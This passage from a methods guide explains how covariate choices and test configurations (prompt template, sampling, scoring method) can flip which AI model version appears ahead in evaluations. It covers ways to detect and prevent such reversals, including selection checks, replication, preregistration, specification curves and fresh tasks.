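In AI evaluations, noise is therefore a risk only for close comparisons. With 400 runs split evenly between two versions, a 1-point lead corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 between version and score. Adjusting for a column of pure noise would reverse that lead roughly 3 times in 1,000. Reversing the 25-point lead in the running example would take a covariate whose correlations with version and score multiply to more than 0.25, and noise will never produce one.

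Real covariates are more dangerous than noise because they are related to both the model versions and their scores. They are also easy to generate, since anyone can count the words, headings and lists in a text answer, and a language model can turn the answer into thousands of numbers.

Hu and Yang give an example using real data on gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats. They started from a regression with 17 genetic measurements and searched 19,007 others for one to add. Adding one of them changed a coefficient from −0.018 to +0.214, with the new value significant at the 10% level, and improved a standard measure of fit. The original coefficient had a standard error of 0.119, so its sign was unknown. The example therefore shows how to produce a significant finding where there was none, which is easier than reversing a well-supported one.

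They propose two ways to catch a hacked sign. The first is to pool the suspicious covariate with similar ones and let automatic selection methods choose those that best predict the outcome. A covariate that matters should be chosen often. In the rat data, these methods never chose any of the covariates that had flipped the two coefficients under study. This result is grounds for suspicion but not proof. A close substitute may have been chosen instead, so the analyst should put the substitute in the regression and see whether the sign stays flipped.

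The second is to repeat the analysis on new data. Suppose a version reportedly trails by 6 points after adjustment, with a standard error of 2.5 from 400 tasks. By Hu and Yang's formula, a replication would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a deficit half that size with a one-sided 5% test.

Tsao and colleagues offer a quick check for papers in which a difference became significant only after adjustment. Adjustment can make a difference significant by changing the estimate or by shrinking its standard error. To raise a t-statistic from 1 to 2 through the standard error alone, the covariates would have to explain about 75% of the outcome variation left unexplained before adjustment, whatever the sample size. Few covariates explain that much, so the estimate has probably changed, and the paper should explain why.

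### Reversals from the test configuration

Evaluators also make choices before running any regression, such as how to word the prompt. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how much these choices matter with three small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B). It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which gave 48 configurations on four benchmarks and 12 on a fifth.

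| Benchmark | What it tests | Largest minority | Orders of the three models that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate | 35.4% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

For each pair of models, the minority is the share of configurations that disagree with the majority about which model is ahead. The "largest minority" is the highest such share across all pairs. On TruthfulQA, the configurations were almost evenly divided over which model was ahead in one pair. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration.

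Both models in each comparison answered the same questions under the same configuration, so adjusting for question difficulty couldn't have revealed these effects. They are interactions between model and configuration, so detecting them requires results from more than one configuration.

Some of the disagreement is expected, because the two scoring methods measure different things. One scores the model's written answer, while the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. On TruthfulQA, the largest minority falls to 36.1% with written answers only and to zero with probabilities only. Leaving out the two least standard settings, a step-by-step prompt and the most random sampling, lowers the largest minority to 40.7% on TruthfulQA and to zero on CrowS-Pairs.

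The measure also counts every difference in score, however small. With about 295 questions per benchmark, some of the reversals are probably near ties that chance could have decided. When Li and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA test for four configurations on random subsets of the questions, the rankings stayed the same apart from one tie, which is reassuring for those four. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current frontier models. It helps to publish the configuration with the score, and to test more than one when the models are close.

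### Plans, specification curves and fresh tasks

*Preregistration* means publishing the plan from step 1 of the checking procedure, or storing it with a date that others can verify, so that readers can compare it with the final analysis. The plan should also fix the test configuration (prompt, sampling settings, scoring method and token limits), because it too can decide the sign. Li and colleagues did part of this by fixing the configurations and the disagreement measure in advance, but they say they chose afterwards which results to highlight.

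A preregistered analysis that adjusts for the wrong covariates will still give the wrong answer. Preregistration is also less convincing if the scores were already public, because the analyst may have known what result the plan would give.

A *specification curve* shows how the remaining choices affect the estimate. The analyst lists every defensible combination of covariates, exclusions and other choices, runs the analysis with each one, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each estimate. *Multiverse analysis* is a closely related method. *Chapter 54 Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks*, part of an online guide to data analysis, states that a result that holds under only one specification does not count as a finding.

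But a finding can hold under every specification and still be wrong. In the example with 20% wrong labels, an analyst could leave difficulty out, adjust for it by regression, or weight the two groups of tasks 50 to 50, 80 to 20 or 20 to 80. The first choice gives +25 points and the other four give about +17. All five put the new version ahead, although it is really 5 points behind. The four adjusted estimates are wrong because they use the same bad labels.

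The count also depends on which covariates the analyst lists. Suppose the labels are correct, but difficulty is one of nine optional covariates and the other eight are irrelevant. Of the 512 possible regressions, 256 include difficulty and give about −5, and 256 omit it and give about +25. This even split is not evidence of which version is better. Dropping the regressions that omit difficulty, a known confounder, would leave only negative estimates, while adding more of them would make most estimates positive, which is the wrong sign.

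A specification curve is most useful for finding which choice determines the sign. Here the marks under the plot would show that the estimate is negative whenever the regression includes difficulty and positive otherwise. The analyst can then ask whether difficulty is a confounder, which can't be decided by counting how many estimates have each sign. Specifications that estimate a different effect, such as those that adjust for a mediator, belong in a separate plot.

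New tasks are the best test of choices made after seeing the results. The evaluator fixes the whole analysis, collects tasks that weren't used to develop it, and runs it once. A covariate that flipped the sign by chance in the old data will almost certainly not do so again. If new tasks are too expensive, the evaluator can split the existing tasks in half at the start, choose the covariates using one half, and report the estimate from the other.

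Collecting new tasks doesn't correct errors that are repeated in the new data. If the two teams in the running example collect new tasks in the same lopsided way and the same people label them with the same 20% error rate, the adjusted difference will again be about +17 points. Running both versions on all the new tasks would give the right sign without any labels.
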